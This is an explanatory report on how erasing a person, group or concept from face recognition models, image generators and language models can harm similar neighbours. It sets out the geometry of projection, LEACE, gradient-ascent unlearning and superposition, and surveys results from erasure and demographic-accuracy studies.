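# Collateral damage to similar people, groups and concepts when one is erased from an AI model

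## What does it mean to erase a concept, and who are its neighbours?

Concept erasure means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer recognises, generates or describes a chosen target, which may be a person, a demographic group, an object or an idea. Some developers want this for privacy, since European data-protection law gives people a right to demand deletion of their personal data. Others want to keep a copyrighted character out of generated pictures, or dangerous chemistry out of a chatbot's answers. But a model has no separate record for each person or idea that a developer could delete. The numbers that store the target also store whatever resembles it, so removing the target can harm its neighbours, which are people or things close to it by some measure that nobody asked to erase. Collateral damage means harm to anything outside the target.

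Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland tried to erase 1,000 people from a face recognition model while keeping it working for everyone else (*Damnatio Memoriae*, 2026). For instance, the model should no longer match a surveillance still of one of the 1,000 to the photograph in that person's identity document. At a strict setting, the original model matched 91.2% of the pairs of photographs that showed the same person from this group. After the team applied its most thorough method, the model matched none of the pairs from the photographs used for the erasure and 10.6% of the pairs from new photographs. In a control group of 1,000 people who were not targeted, correct matches fell from 98.8% to 95.2%.

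That last drop is small, but it is an average, so it could reflect a small loss across the whole control group or a large loss for the few members who look like someone on the list.

### How models measure closeness

A face recognition model turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the Idiap model). It helps to picture the list as an arrow. Two photographs are similar, as far as the model is concerned, when their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

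cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular arrows. Face models usually rescale every arrow to length 1, so that a · b alone is the cosine.

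Training pulls photographs of one person together and pushes different people apart. Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, uses CosFace, a common training objective that enforces a fixed margin between people and so produces one tight cluster per person. For verification, the trained system compares two photographs and declares a match if their cosine exceeds a threshold. For identification, it searches a gallery of enrolled people and returns the closest one, if that score also exceeds a threshold. Neighbours matter more in identification, because a face can exceed the threshold for the right person and still be matched to somebody else in the gallery who is closer, as *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) points out for generated faces.

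Text-to-image diffusion models use embeddings to steer. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which act on the image network at many of these steps through connections known as cross-attention, as *TRACE* (2025) describes. At each step the network predicts the noise both with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

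ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + ω [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

In this formula, z is the unfinished picture, c the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and ω the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some safety methods subtract another term to push the picture away from unwanted content. Other methods retrain the model to respond to the target's name as if it were something else. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this replacement concept is usually a generic term or an empty prompt.

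In a language model, the corresponding lists of numbers are hidden states, which the network updates layer by layer as it processes a text. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) treats part of each layer as a store of keys and values. For example, a hidden state that represents the Eiffel Tower is a key k. Multiplying k by a weight matrix W gives a value v, which contains what the model has learnt about the tower. To edit a fact, a developer changes W so that the same key gives a new value. This account is simplified, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says only that facts are partly localised in these layers.

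### What counts as erasing

The classical way to remove a target is to delete the examples of it, called the forget set, and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that aim to match this retrained model. They define unlearning as exact if it gives the same probability distribution over models as retraining, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a set tolerance. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers mostly adjust the existing model, and often nobody trains the reference model needed to check how closely the adjusted one matches it.

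Editing a fact has a narrower aim. The developer picks one fact, such as the capital of France, and changes the weights until the model gives a different answer. Suppressing a capability is much broader. For example, a developer may want a model to score lower on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whichever training documents that knowledge came from. These categories overlap in practice. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing methods can make a model forget better than ordinary unlearning methods do, though most combinations in that study still fell short of the retrained reference.

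The choice determines what counts as damage. If retraining is the standard, worse performance on a neighbour after erasure is collateral damage only if the retrained model would have done better. With editing and suppression, someone has to decide what belongs to the concept and what is a neighbour. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Losing the ability to discuss the films is a success if the request covered them and collateral damage if it didn't.

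Retraining a face recognition model without someone's photographs does not stop it from recognising them. Öztürk and colleagues kept the 1,000 people out of the Idiap model's training data from the start, yet it still matched 91.2% of their pairs at a threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000. Zakharov also notes that photographs of a person form a tight cluster even if the training set contained none of them. The model has learnt a general way of telling faces apart, and it works on strangers. Making someone unrecognisable therefore requires deliberately damaging the model's treatment of that one face, which is riskier for similar faces than leaving some photographs out.

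Image generators have a similar problem. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains the model. Photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween may remain in the training data, so the new model may still be able to draw him. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might prevent this, but it would severely damage the model's ability to draw other things.

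Methods that alter an existing image generator also differ in how thoroughly they remove a concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between steering the model away from a concept, which may leave its knowledge of the concept intact, and destroying its ability to produce the concept. They suggest that destruction is harder to undo but may affect more nearby concepts. If so, two methods that hide the target equally well could affect its neighbours very differently.

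### Four kinds of neighbour

Some neighbours look like the target. Face recognition systems can confuse look-alikes even when nothing has been erased. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier test on 400 pairs of unrelated doppelgängers, in which face recognition systems wrongly matched about 30% of the pairs, compared with 0.1% of random pairs of people.

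Other neighbours are close in meaning. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark for image generators that tests visual similarity and closeness in meaning separately. One part erases "cat" and checks "tiger", which looks similar. Another erases one half of a familiar pair, such as "sun", and checks the other half, "moon".

Demographic peers share an attribute with the target, such as gender or age group. Other neighbours are close only in the model's internal representation. Hu and colleagues found that language models store different facts in directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular, so editing one fact can alter another that has no obvious connection to it.

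These kinds of neighbour often coincide, but not always. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared embedding space. If the target is young women, old women share their gender and young men share their age band, so both groups are demographic peers with the same number of shared attributes. In CLIP, though, young women have a cosine similarity of 0.945 with old women and only 0.885 with young men.

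A model's internal representation of similarity can also differ from human judgement. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the same face comparisons to 177 people and 10 face recognition networks. For photographs of different people, the average correlation between the humans' similarity rankings and the networks' was −0.19, so faces that looked less alike to people tended to score as more alike in the networks. This result comes from only seven pairs and older open-source networks, so I would not assume the correlation is negative in general. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the judgements of 864 people and found partial agreement. The networks matched human judgements about equally well on random pairs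 of frontal synthetic faces. On pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, some matched clearly better than others, but none fully explained the human judgements.

People also differ in the resemblances they see. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked participants which of two altered faces was closer to an original. White and Asian participants gave more weight to the proportions of the face when it belonged to their own group, and more to skin colour and cheek shape when it belonged to the other. Models' ability to distinguish similar faces has also changed. According to *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, commercial systems from 2011 to 2014 could not tell identical twins apart, but the later network in that study did so better than humans. The claim that "similar people suffer more" can therefore be tested only once the measure of similarity and the model are specified.

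### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is that the model gets worse at recognising or drawing the neighbour. Amara and colleagues erased "koala" from an image generator and found that the altered models had trouble drawing a tree kangaroo. They also found visible distortions in pictures of things they had not erased.

The model may also replace a neighbour with something else. The image can then look clean but show the wrong thing, which a test of image quality alone would miss. Two of the five erasure methods in the same study frequently produced images unrelated to the prompt.

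The third harm, redistribution, occurs when a neighbouring label absorbs the target's cases, and it is easy to mistake for an improvement. Haruna and colleagues had CLIP sort face photographs under four labels (young woman, young man, old woman, old man) and then disabled "young woman". In one version of CLIP, accuracy on old women rose by 71.19 percentage points, while accuracy on young men rose by 0.88. Disabling a label can only move photographs that previously carried it, so the whole gain must come from old women whom CLIP had labelled "young woman". The photographs of actual young women also had to move to other labels, and the study shows one that ended up under "old woman" after a related method was used. The "old woman" label therefore becomes less reliable, even though old women receive it more often.

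### The measures

| Measure | What it captures | Better for neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| True match rate | Share of same-person pairs that the system accepts | Higher |
| False match rate | Share of different-person pairs that the system accepts | Lower |
| True-positive identification rate | Share of searches for an enrolled person that return that person, above the threshold | Higher |
| False-positive identification rate | Share of searches for someone not enrolled that return a match anyway | Lower |
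| CLIP score | Cosine similarity between a picture and a text in CLIP, often times 100 | Higher, against the neighbour's own prompt |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the feature statistics of two sets of pictures | Lower |
| Neighbour accuracy | Share of neighbour cases that come out right | Higher |

The true match rate means little without the false match rate, since a lax threshold accepts everybody. Researchers usually fix the false match rate, at 1 in 10,000 for instance, and report the true match rate at that setting. Even then, a model can score well on verification and fail at identification. One of the methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested pushes the embeddings of each erased person's photographs away from their average. With this method, the true match rate for retained people was 99.8%, but their true-positive identification rate at the strictest setting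 fell from 90.2% to zero. The erased people's scattered embeddings were still in the gallery and scored highly against strangers, which forced the threshold so high that no retained person could clear it.

CLIP scores have a narrow useful range, so a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in the pictures. In tests by Lu and colleagues, two erasure methods scored 31.2 and 28.8 on unrelated concepts, but a classifier recognised the intended concept in 75.0% of the pictures from one method and 52.2% from the other.

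FID compares whole collections. It runs both sets of pictures through an image classifier, summarises the resulting features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low value means that the two collections look alike overall. If the prompts cover thousands of subjects and three of them are badly damaged, FID may hardly move.

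Neighbour accuracy addresses the problem more directly, if the list contains the right neighbours. Amara and colleagues call it "sensitivity" and use CLIP to judge whether a picture shows the neighbour in the prompt. For visually similar objects, sensitivity was 85.0% in the original generator and 66.4% after erasure with a method named MACE. The original generator already got 15% of these pictures wrong, so the score after erasure should be compared with 85.0% rather than 100%.

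## Why would erasing one thing disturb the things near it?

The simplest way to erase someone from a face recognition model is to find the direction that person's embeddings point in and remove it from every embedding the model produces. Other people's embeddings also point partly in that direction, so they change too, by an amount we can calculate with basic geometry.

### Removing one direction

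Let u be an arrow of length 1 along the direction to remove, such as the average of the target's embeddings. For any embedding a, the dot product a · u measures how far a extends along u. Subtracting that part leaves an arrow perpendicular to u:

a′ = a − (a · u) u

This operation is a projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses it to remove gender from word embeddings. Haruna and colleagues apply it to CLIP and then rescale each embedding to length 1, as a face recognition model would.

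Now take two photographs of a bystander, someone nobody asked to erase. The photographs have similarity s, and each has cosine c with u. Both lose the same piece, c times u. This lowers their dot product from s to s − c² and the squared length of each from 1 to 1 − c². After rescaling, their similarity is

(s − c²) / (1 − c²)

If the photographs started with a similarity of 0.70, the results are as follows.

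| Cosine c with the removed direction | Similarity after removal | Similarity a pair needs before removal to reach 0.60 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.699 | 0.601 |
| 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.636 |
| 0.6 | 0.531 | 0.744 |

Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so a cosine of 0.05 is close to chance. The bystander at 0.05 loses almost nothing, while the one at 0.6 loses 0.169. For a cosine c, the exact loss is c²(1 − s)/(1 − c²), so doubling a small c roughly quadruples the loss, and the average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot.

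The match threshold determines whether the loss causes any errors. With a threshold of 0.50, all three pairs still match, so the true match rate does not change. With a threshold of 0.60, the pair at c = 0.6 fails and the other two pass. For that bystander, the projection has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.744. Someone whose photographs usually score above 0.8 against each other would rarely fail to match, but someone whose photographs usually score about 0.7 would fail most of the time.

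The same formula explains why the method erases the target. If there are many photographs of a person and every pair has similarity s, each photograph has a cosine c of about √s with their average. Then c² is about s, so the new similarity between any two photographs is about zero.

Two different people who both resemble the target also become less alike. If their photographs have a similarity of 0.45 with each other and a cosine of 0.6 with u, the projection lowers their similarity to 0.14, because most of what they had in common was their resemblance to the target. The system is then less likely to confuse them. The gap between their score and a same-person score that started at 0.70 widens from 0.25 to 0.39, so a lower threshold could restore the lost matches without matching these two people to each other.

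However, lowering the threshold makes it easier to mistake a stranger for the bystander. Suppose a stranger's photograph is perpendicular to u and has a similarity of 0.30 with the bystander at c = 0.6. The projection removes nothing that the two share, but it shortens the bystander's arrow, and the rescaling then raises their similarity to 0.375, even though the bystander now matches themselves less well.

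Damage adds up when a developer removes several directions related to the bystander. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum of their squared cosines replaces c² in the formula. Erasing four people, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the bystander, gives 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, which is as much damage as erasing one person with a cosine of 0.6. If the directions overlap, each one counts only for the part of it that earlier removals left behind. Damage does not add up this way when the directions are unrelated to the bystander. The two photographs then have different cosines with each direction, often with opposite signs, so on average their similarity stays about the same.

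Each projection also leaves fewer dimensions and shortens the embeddings. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that the embeddings shrink to zero as the steps accumulate. This method could not erase all 1,000 people on the Idiap list, because removing 512 independent directions from a 512-dimensional space leaves nothing.

In language models, successive removals can interact less predictably. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from one model raised the model's loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. A higher loss means the model gives the right answer a lower probability. After two unrelated concepts were also removed, the loss fell to 4.85, so the erased fact had partly returned.

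### What LEACE guarantees

Removing one direction may leave other traces of a concept, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeat the projection in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of an embedding's entries, to predict the concept. They project out the direction it uses, train another classifier on what remains, and continue until linear classifiers can do little better than guess. This method is called iterative nullspace projection. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

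Every extra round of erasure risks removing something unrelated. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single projection along the line between the two classes' average embeddings protected against linear classifiers as well as 10 to 15 rounds of the iterative method, and changed words' nearest neighbours less. When they added random projections to their own method, its overall effects on the embedding space matched those of the iterative method, which suggests that many of the iterative rounds disturb the space much as random removals would.

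Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance. It transforms the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, projects, then reverses the transformation. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this reduces to simple projection if the data already have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variance. To erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still did not erase them completely.

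This guarantee covers only the erased concept, not its neighbours. The edit changes embeddings as little as possible on average, but those that extend furthest along the removed direction still move the most. The theorem also does not require the target's average embedding to be perpendicular to everyone else's, although Haruna and colleagues cite it for that condition when they argue that perfect forgetting is impossible in CLIP.

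In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what else LEACE leaves unprotected by erasing one attribute at a time from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new photographs, so nonlinear classifiers could still recover most of the information.

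Their other experiment shows that erasing one attribute can damage a correlated one. In a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, they erased the presence of a chest tube, a drain that doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. A linear classifier's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs then fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

Erasing the concept of a tube with LEACE also affects the detection of collapsed lungs, because LEACE makes any linear score average the same for X-rays with and without a tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If a collapsed lung raises the classifier's score by d in both groups, the group with tubes would otherwise score 0.77d higher on average. To equalize the averages, the score must be 0.77d lower for a patient with a tube than for a patient without one who has the same diagnosis. In the experiment,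 collapsed lungs treated with a tube did become harder to detect than untreated ones.

The loss depended heavily on the kind of classifier and the strength of the correlation. A small neural network lost only 0.021 on the X-rays. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the part of the linear classifier's loss that came from comparing people with and without the erased attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014. LEACE did not fully hide the tube on the X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier given that diagnosis still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.606. When He and colleagues equalised the averages within each diagnosis instead of across all patients, the linear classifier's loss on collapsed lungs fell from 0.176 to 0.042.

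### Updates that point the same way

Many unlearning methods change the model's weights rather than its embeddings. The most direct is gradient ascent. The gradient of the loss on an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and gradient ascent moves them along it, to make the model worse on the target. If gₜ is the target's gradient, g_b is a bystander's and η is the size of a small step, the bystander's loss changes by approximately

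η (gₜ · g_b)

If the two gradients point the same way, erasing the target also harms the bystander. If they are perpendicular, the first small step doesn't affect the bystander, and if they point in opposite directions, the bystander improves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, use a dot product of this kind to compare how much different unlearning methods harm the knowledge they should preserve.

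Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the damage for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the deleted example by a fixed factor greater than 1. It also shifts the prediction for every other example in proportion to that example's dot product with the deleted one. The expected extra loss on another example, compared with retraining without the deleted one, is mainly proportional to the square of this dot product. For examples of equal length, the extra loss at a cosine of 0.6 is therefore about four times that at 0.3 and 144 times that at 0.05.

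They also tested image classifiers, where no such formula applies. They used gradient ascent to delete half the training pictures of couches from a classifier with 100 categories. Accuracy was then 98.6% on all retained training pictures and 66.6% on the retained couch pictures, while a retrained model scored 99.9% and 99.7%. The retained couch pictures are very close neighbours of the deleted ones because they belong to the same category. Among other pictures, accuracy also fell more for those closer to the deleted ones.

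Further training on the retained data can repair some of this damage. In Dolgova and Stich's analysis of methods that assign random labels to the deleted examples, such training can restore the right answers on the retained examples, but the model may still get new examples near the deleted ones wrong. If a person resembles the target, for instance, the model could correctly identify them in the photographs used for the repair but not in new ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose answers change more on retained texts closer to the forgotten ones.

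However, closeness between updates differs from closeness in meaning. Sondej and Yang (2025) report in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that when Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, unlearns that the capital of France is Paris, it also unlearns that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly.

The 84% is the cosine similarity (0.84) between two weight updates, one for "Paris" and one for "Madrid", each computed only on the answer. It is not the share of questions about Spain that the model got wrong, or the drop in its confidence in Madrid. If the two gradients have the same length, a very small step against Paris lowers the log-probability of Madrid 84% as much as that of Paris. If the lengths differ, or after many steps, the damage to Madrid could be larger or smaller.

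The figure is high because of how a layer computes its update. For one word position, the update is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer and the gradients arriving from its output. The cosine between two such updates is the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their gradients, so values of 0.95 and 0.88 would give about 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts and gradients somewhat less so. Most ways of making "Paris" less likely, such as damaging how the model processes the word "capital", would also affect "Madrid".

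Sentences with the same meaning can be far apart by this measure. The German version of the fact about Paris scored 54%, the Russian version 16% and the Portuguese version only 4%. So the update for Paris had far more in common with a different fact in English than with the same fact in Portuguese. Facts about salt and diamonds scored about 10%, and a sentence about a quiet library scored about −1%.

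If shared parts of the updates cause the damage, filtering them out should reduce it. Sondej and Yang used Rome, the capital of Italy, to identify which rows and columns of a weight matrix were likely to affect other capitals, and left those out of the update for Paris. The disruption to Madrid was then 5% as large as the desired effect on a rephrased question about Paris, compared with 33% when they filtered individual weights. The test covered only one matrix and a handful of facts, but it suggests that much of the damage to similar facts comes from features they all share, which unlearning could avoid changing.

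### Superposition

Things that have little in common can also share directions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks and found that they could store more features than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, but with some interference between the features. By the usual definition, given in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), two features interfere when the dot product of their directions is not zero.

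A network can store three features in two dimensions by pointing their arrows 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. The network can therefore tell the features apart, as long as they appear one at a time.

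Projecting out the first arrow removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others, so their readings fall from 1 to 0.75 unless the network rescales them. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the readings. The second and third features still do not activate each other, because their dot product is now −0.75, which the network still turns into zero. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes the general point that nonlinear readouts can filter interference, so a shared direction does not guarantee visible damage.

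Features that share directions need not resemble each other. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that interference harms a model's performance most when two features appear together, so features that rarely appear together are well suited to superposition. A model might therefore use overlapping directions for two people who never appear in the same text and have nothing obvious in common. This would explain some of the damage to seemingly unrelated facts that studies of model editing report.

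Representations of people, places and other entities overlap to varying degrees. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats two entities as superposed if their hidden states align beyond a chosen threshold in at least one layer, and warns that an attacker could exploit such pairs. Researchers can use this definition to search for entities likely to be harmed before erasing anything, instead of guessing from appearance or meaning. But the number of pairs depends on the threshold, and alignment alone does not show how much erasing one entity with a given unlearning method will harm the other.

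### An experiment that changes the entanglement

A correlation between closeness and damage could have other causes. For example, entities close to the target may be harder for the model to begin with. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to test the cause directly by training models with different amounts of entanglement, or shared structure between two areas of knowledge.

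They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved the parameters of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During the special phase of training, biology articles could change only these reserved parameters. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learnt to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

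The six models spent the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training in this phase. The team compared each model's final hidden states for biology articles with those for other articles, using three measures of separation. All three increased as the phase got longer, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

Next they applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while continuing normal training on other text.
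- Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values.
- Representation misdirection pushes the model's activations on biology text in random directions and holds its activations on other text near their original values.

A method can always avoid collateral damage by forgetting very little, so the team compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. They measured collateral damage as the rise in loss on articles outside biology and its neighbouring subjects. With weighted gradient ascent, this damage was roughly a quarter as large in the least entangled models as in the model with ordinary training. The ratio was similar with representation misdirection, though the damage was tiny in all six models. With weight divergence, the difference was only about 1.3-fold and the error ranges overlapped,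 so that result is weak evidence by itself.

The team also measured damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the methods tried to protect. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the less entangled ones. The models ranked in the same order under weight divergence, though the error ranges overlapped. Under representation misdirection, the order was unclear.

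This evidence is causal because the team changed the models and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. Earlier studies had used a given model and varied the data or the method, so either could have explained a difference in damage. However, the intervention also confined biology to a small set of parameters, so the location of the knowledge changed along with its entanglement, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties may have changed too. The team also trained only one model at each level of entanglement, and the five runs behind the error ranges repeated only the unlearning, so chance differences in training may have affected the results. In the test of representation misdirection, for example, the 20% model did about as well as the least entangled ones.

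The experiment erased biology, a whole subject, so its results may not apply to erasing one person. It compares whole models and finds that more entangled models are damaged more on average. That could be true even if the damage within each model fell evenly on everything outside biology. The retain cost is an average over culture, geography, history and other subjects, so it cannot show a severe loss for a few entities. The subjects closest to biology were damaged more, but they were also the ones the methods did not protect, so closeness may not be the only reason.

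Individuals are also harder to separate than school subjects. Biology had well over 100 million words and word fragments of training text, enough to fill a reserved part of the network, whereas a private person might appear in a few sentences. Two look-alikes share real facial features that a model needs to describe either of them. Because a face recognition model also works on strangers, it has no stored knowledge of each person that a developer could have kept separate during training.

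## Do look-alikes lose accuracy when a person is removed from a face recognition model?

Removing a person can reduce accuracy more for look-alikes than for other people only if the model places some faces closer to that person's than others. Tests of unaltered face recognition systems show that they do this, and that the closest faces tend to belong to people of the same sex, ethnicity and age group. Studies of erasure have mostly measured the average loss of accuracy for everyone else, which doesn't show whether look-alikes lose more.

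### Which faces a model puts close together

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed true matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. False match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, so the crowding depends on the model as well as on the faces.

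Grother and colleagues also cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which the false match rate was about 100 times as high for strangers of the same age, sex and race as for random pairs. If a population were divided into 100 groups of equal size, one random pair in 100 would come from the same group, and a hundredfold rate within groups would mean that these pairs accounted for nearly all false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with tables from March 2025, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in pristine photographs.

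Most people of the same gender and race are not look-alikes. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) had five commercial face recognition algorithms compare 333 people with one another. All five gave higher similarity scores to strangers of the same gender and race, while an iris recognition algorithm did not. The team split the pattern of scores into independent components and checked which ones grouped people by gender and race. This grouping explained about 10% of the variation in scores, ranging from 6% to 14% between algorithms. Components that did not significantly group people by gender and race accounted for 62% of the variation. The study did not test age, and it inferred these results from scores because companies keep their embeddings private.

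Erasing a woman may reduce accuracy for other women more than erasing a man does for other men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports similarity scores from ArcFace, a common type of face recognition model, for three ethnic groups. In each group, photographs of two different women tended to score higher than photographs of two different men, and two photographs of the same woman tended to score lower than two of the same man. Both differences increase the loss predicted by the projection formula from the previous section, but none of the erasure studies below tests whether women lose more accuracy.

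### Erasing ten people

Zakharov reverses the usual training objective and pushes photographs of the same person apart. For each pair of photographs of a target, the dispersion loss adds a penalty of

max(0, m + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings and m is a margin, set to 0.2. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 costs 0.8, and the penalty disappears only when the cosine reaches −0.2. A second version, hard dispersion, penalises each photograph only for its similarity to the closest other photograph of the same person. This concentrates the training on the strongest links within the cluster.

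Each run erased 10 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with about 15 training photographs per person. Before erasure, when a search used a photograph of one of these people, the top result was another photograph of the same person 98.2% of the time. Hard dispersion reduced this to 65.9%, or to 56.3% after Zakharov added 75,000 photographs of other people to the gallery. For a test set of 500 people who were not erased, the rate stayed at 98.8%. Their mean average precision, a stricter measure that also considers how high a person's other photographs rank, fell from 89.1% to 87.5%.

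Accuracy on other people fell more when Zakharov erased 10 people from another collection, VGGFace2, each with about 145 training photographs. The test here was to match frontal and profile photographs of 500 other people, with the 75,000 extra photographs in the gallery. Hard dispersion lowered mean average precision from 70.1% to 57.3%, compared with 67.0% after the CelebA erasure. The right person came first in 69.7% of searches, down from 74.1%. Neither experiment included training to protect other people, and Zakharov attributes the larger drop partly to that.

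Some targets were much easier to erase than others, and the number of photographs did not explain why. Zakharov suggests that the difference might come from how the original model represents each person.

### Erasing thousands

Öztürk and colleagues worked on a larger scale and separated bystanders into two groups. The retained people are the 100,000 on whom they trained the model. The untouched people are the control group mentioned earlier, 1,000 people the model had never seen. They chose another 1,000 or 5,000 unseen people to erase, equal to 1% or 5% of the training population.

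The distinction matters because every erasure method also continued the normal training on the 100,000 retained people. This training directly protects accuracy for the retained people, but helps untouched people only if the protection generalises. Results for untouched people also better indicate how a deployed system would perform, since Grother and colleagues note that deployed algorithms usually process people who were not in their training data.

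The team tested both of Zakharov's losses and three methods of their own:

- Centroid push, mentioned earlier, moves a person's photographs away from their average.
- Extended CosFace trains the model to treat every photograph of an erased person as if it showed a different individual.
- The orthonormal frame gives every such photograph a fixed direction of its own, nearly perpendicular to the other assigned directions and to the retained people.

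They ran these on three networks: iResNet-34, which is a convolutional network, and two vision transformers, the smaller ViT-S and the larger ViT-B.

### Verification

Most methods only slightly reduced verification accuracy for people who were not erased, at a threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000. After 1,000 people were erased from iResNet-34, both dispersion losses and extended CosFace left the true match rate for retained people at 100%. For untouched people, it fell from 98.8% to between 97.8% and 98.2%. The drop is at most one percentage point, but it raised the share of missed matches from 1.2% to about 2%.

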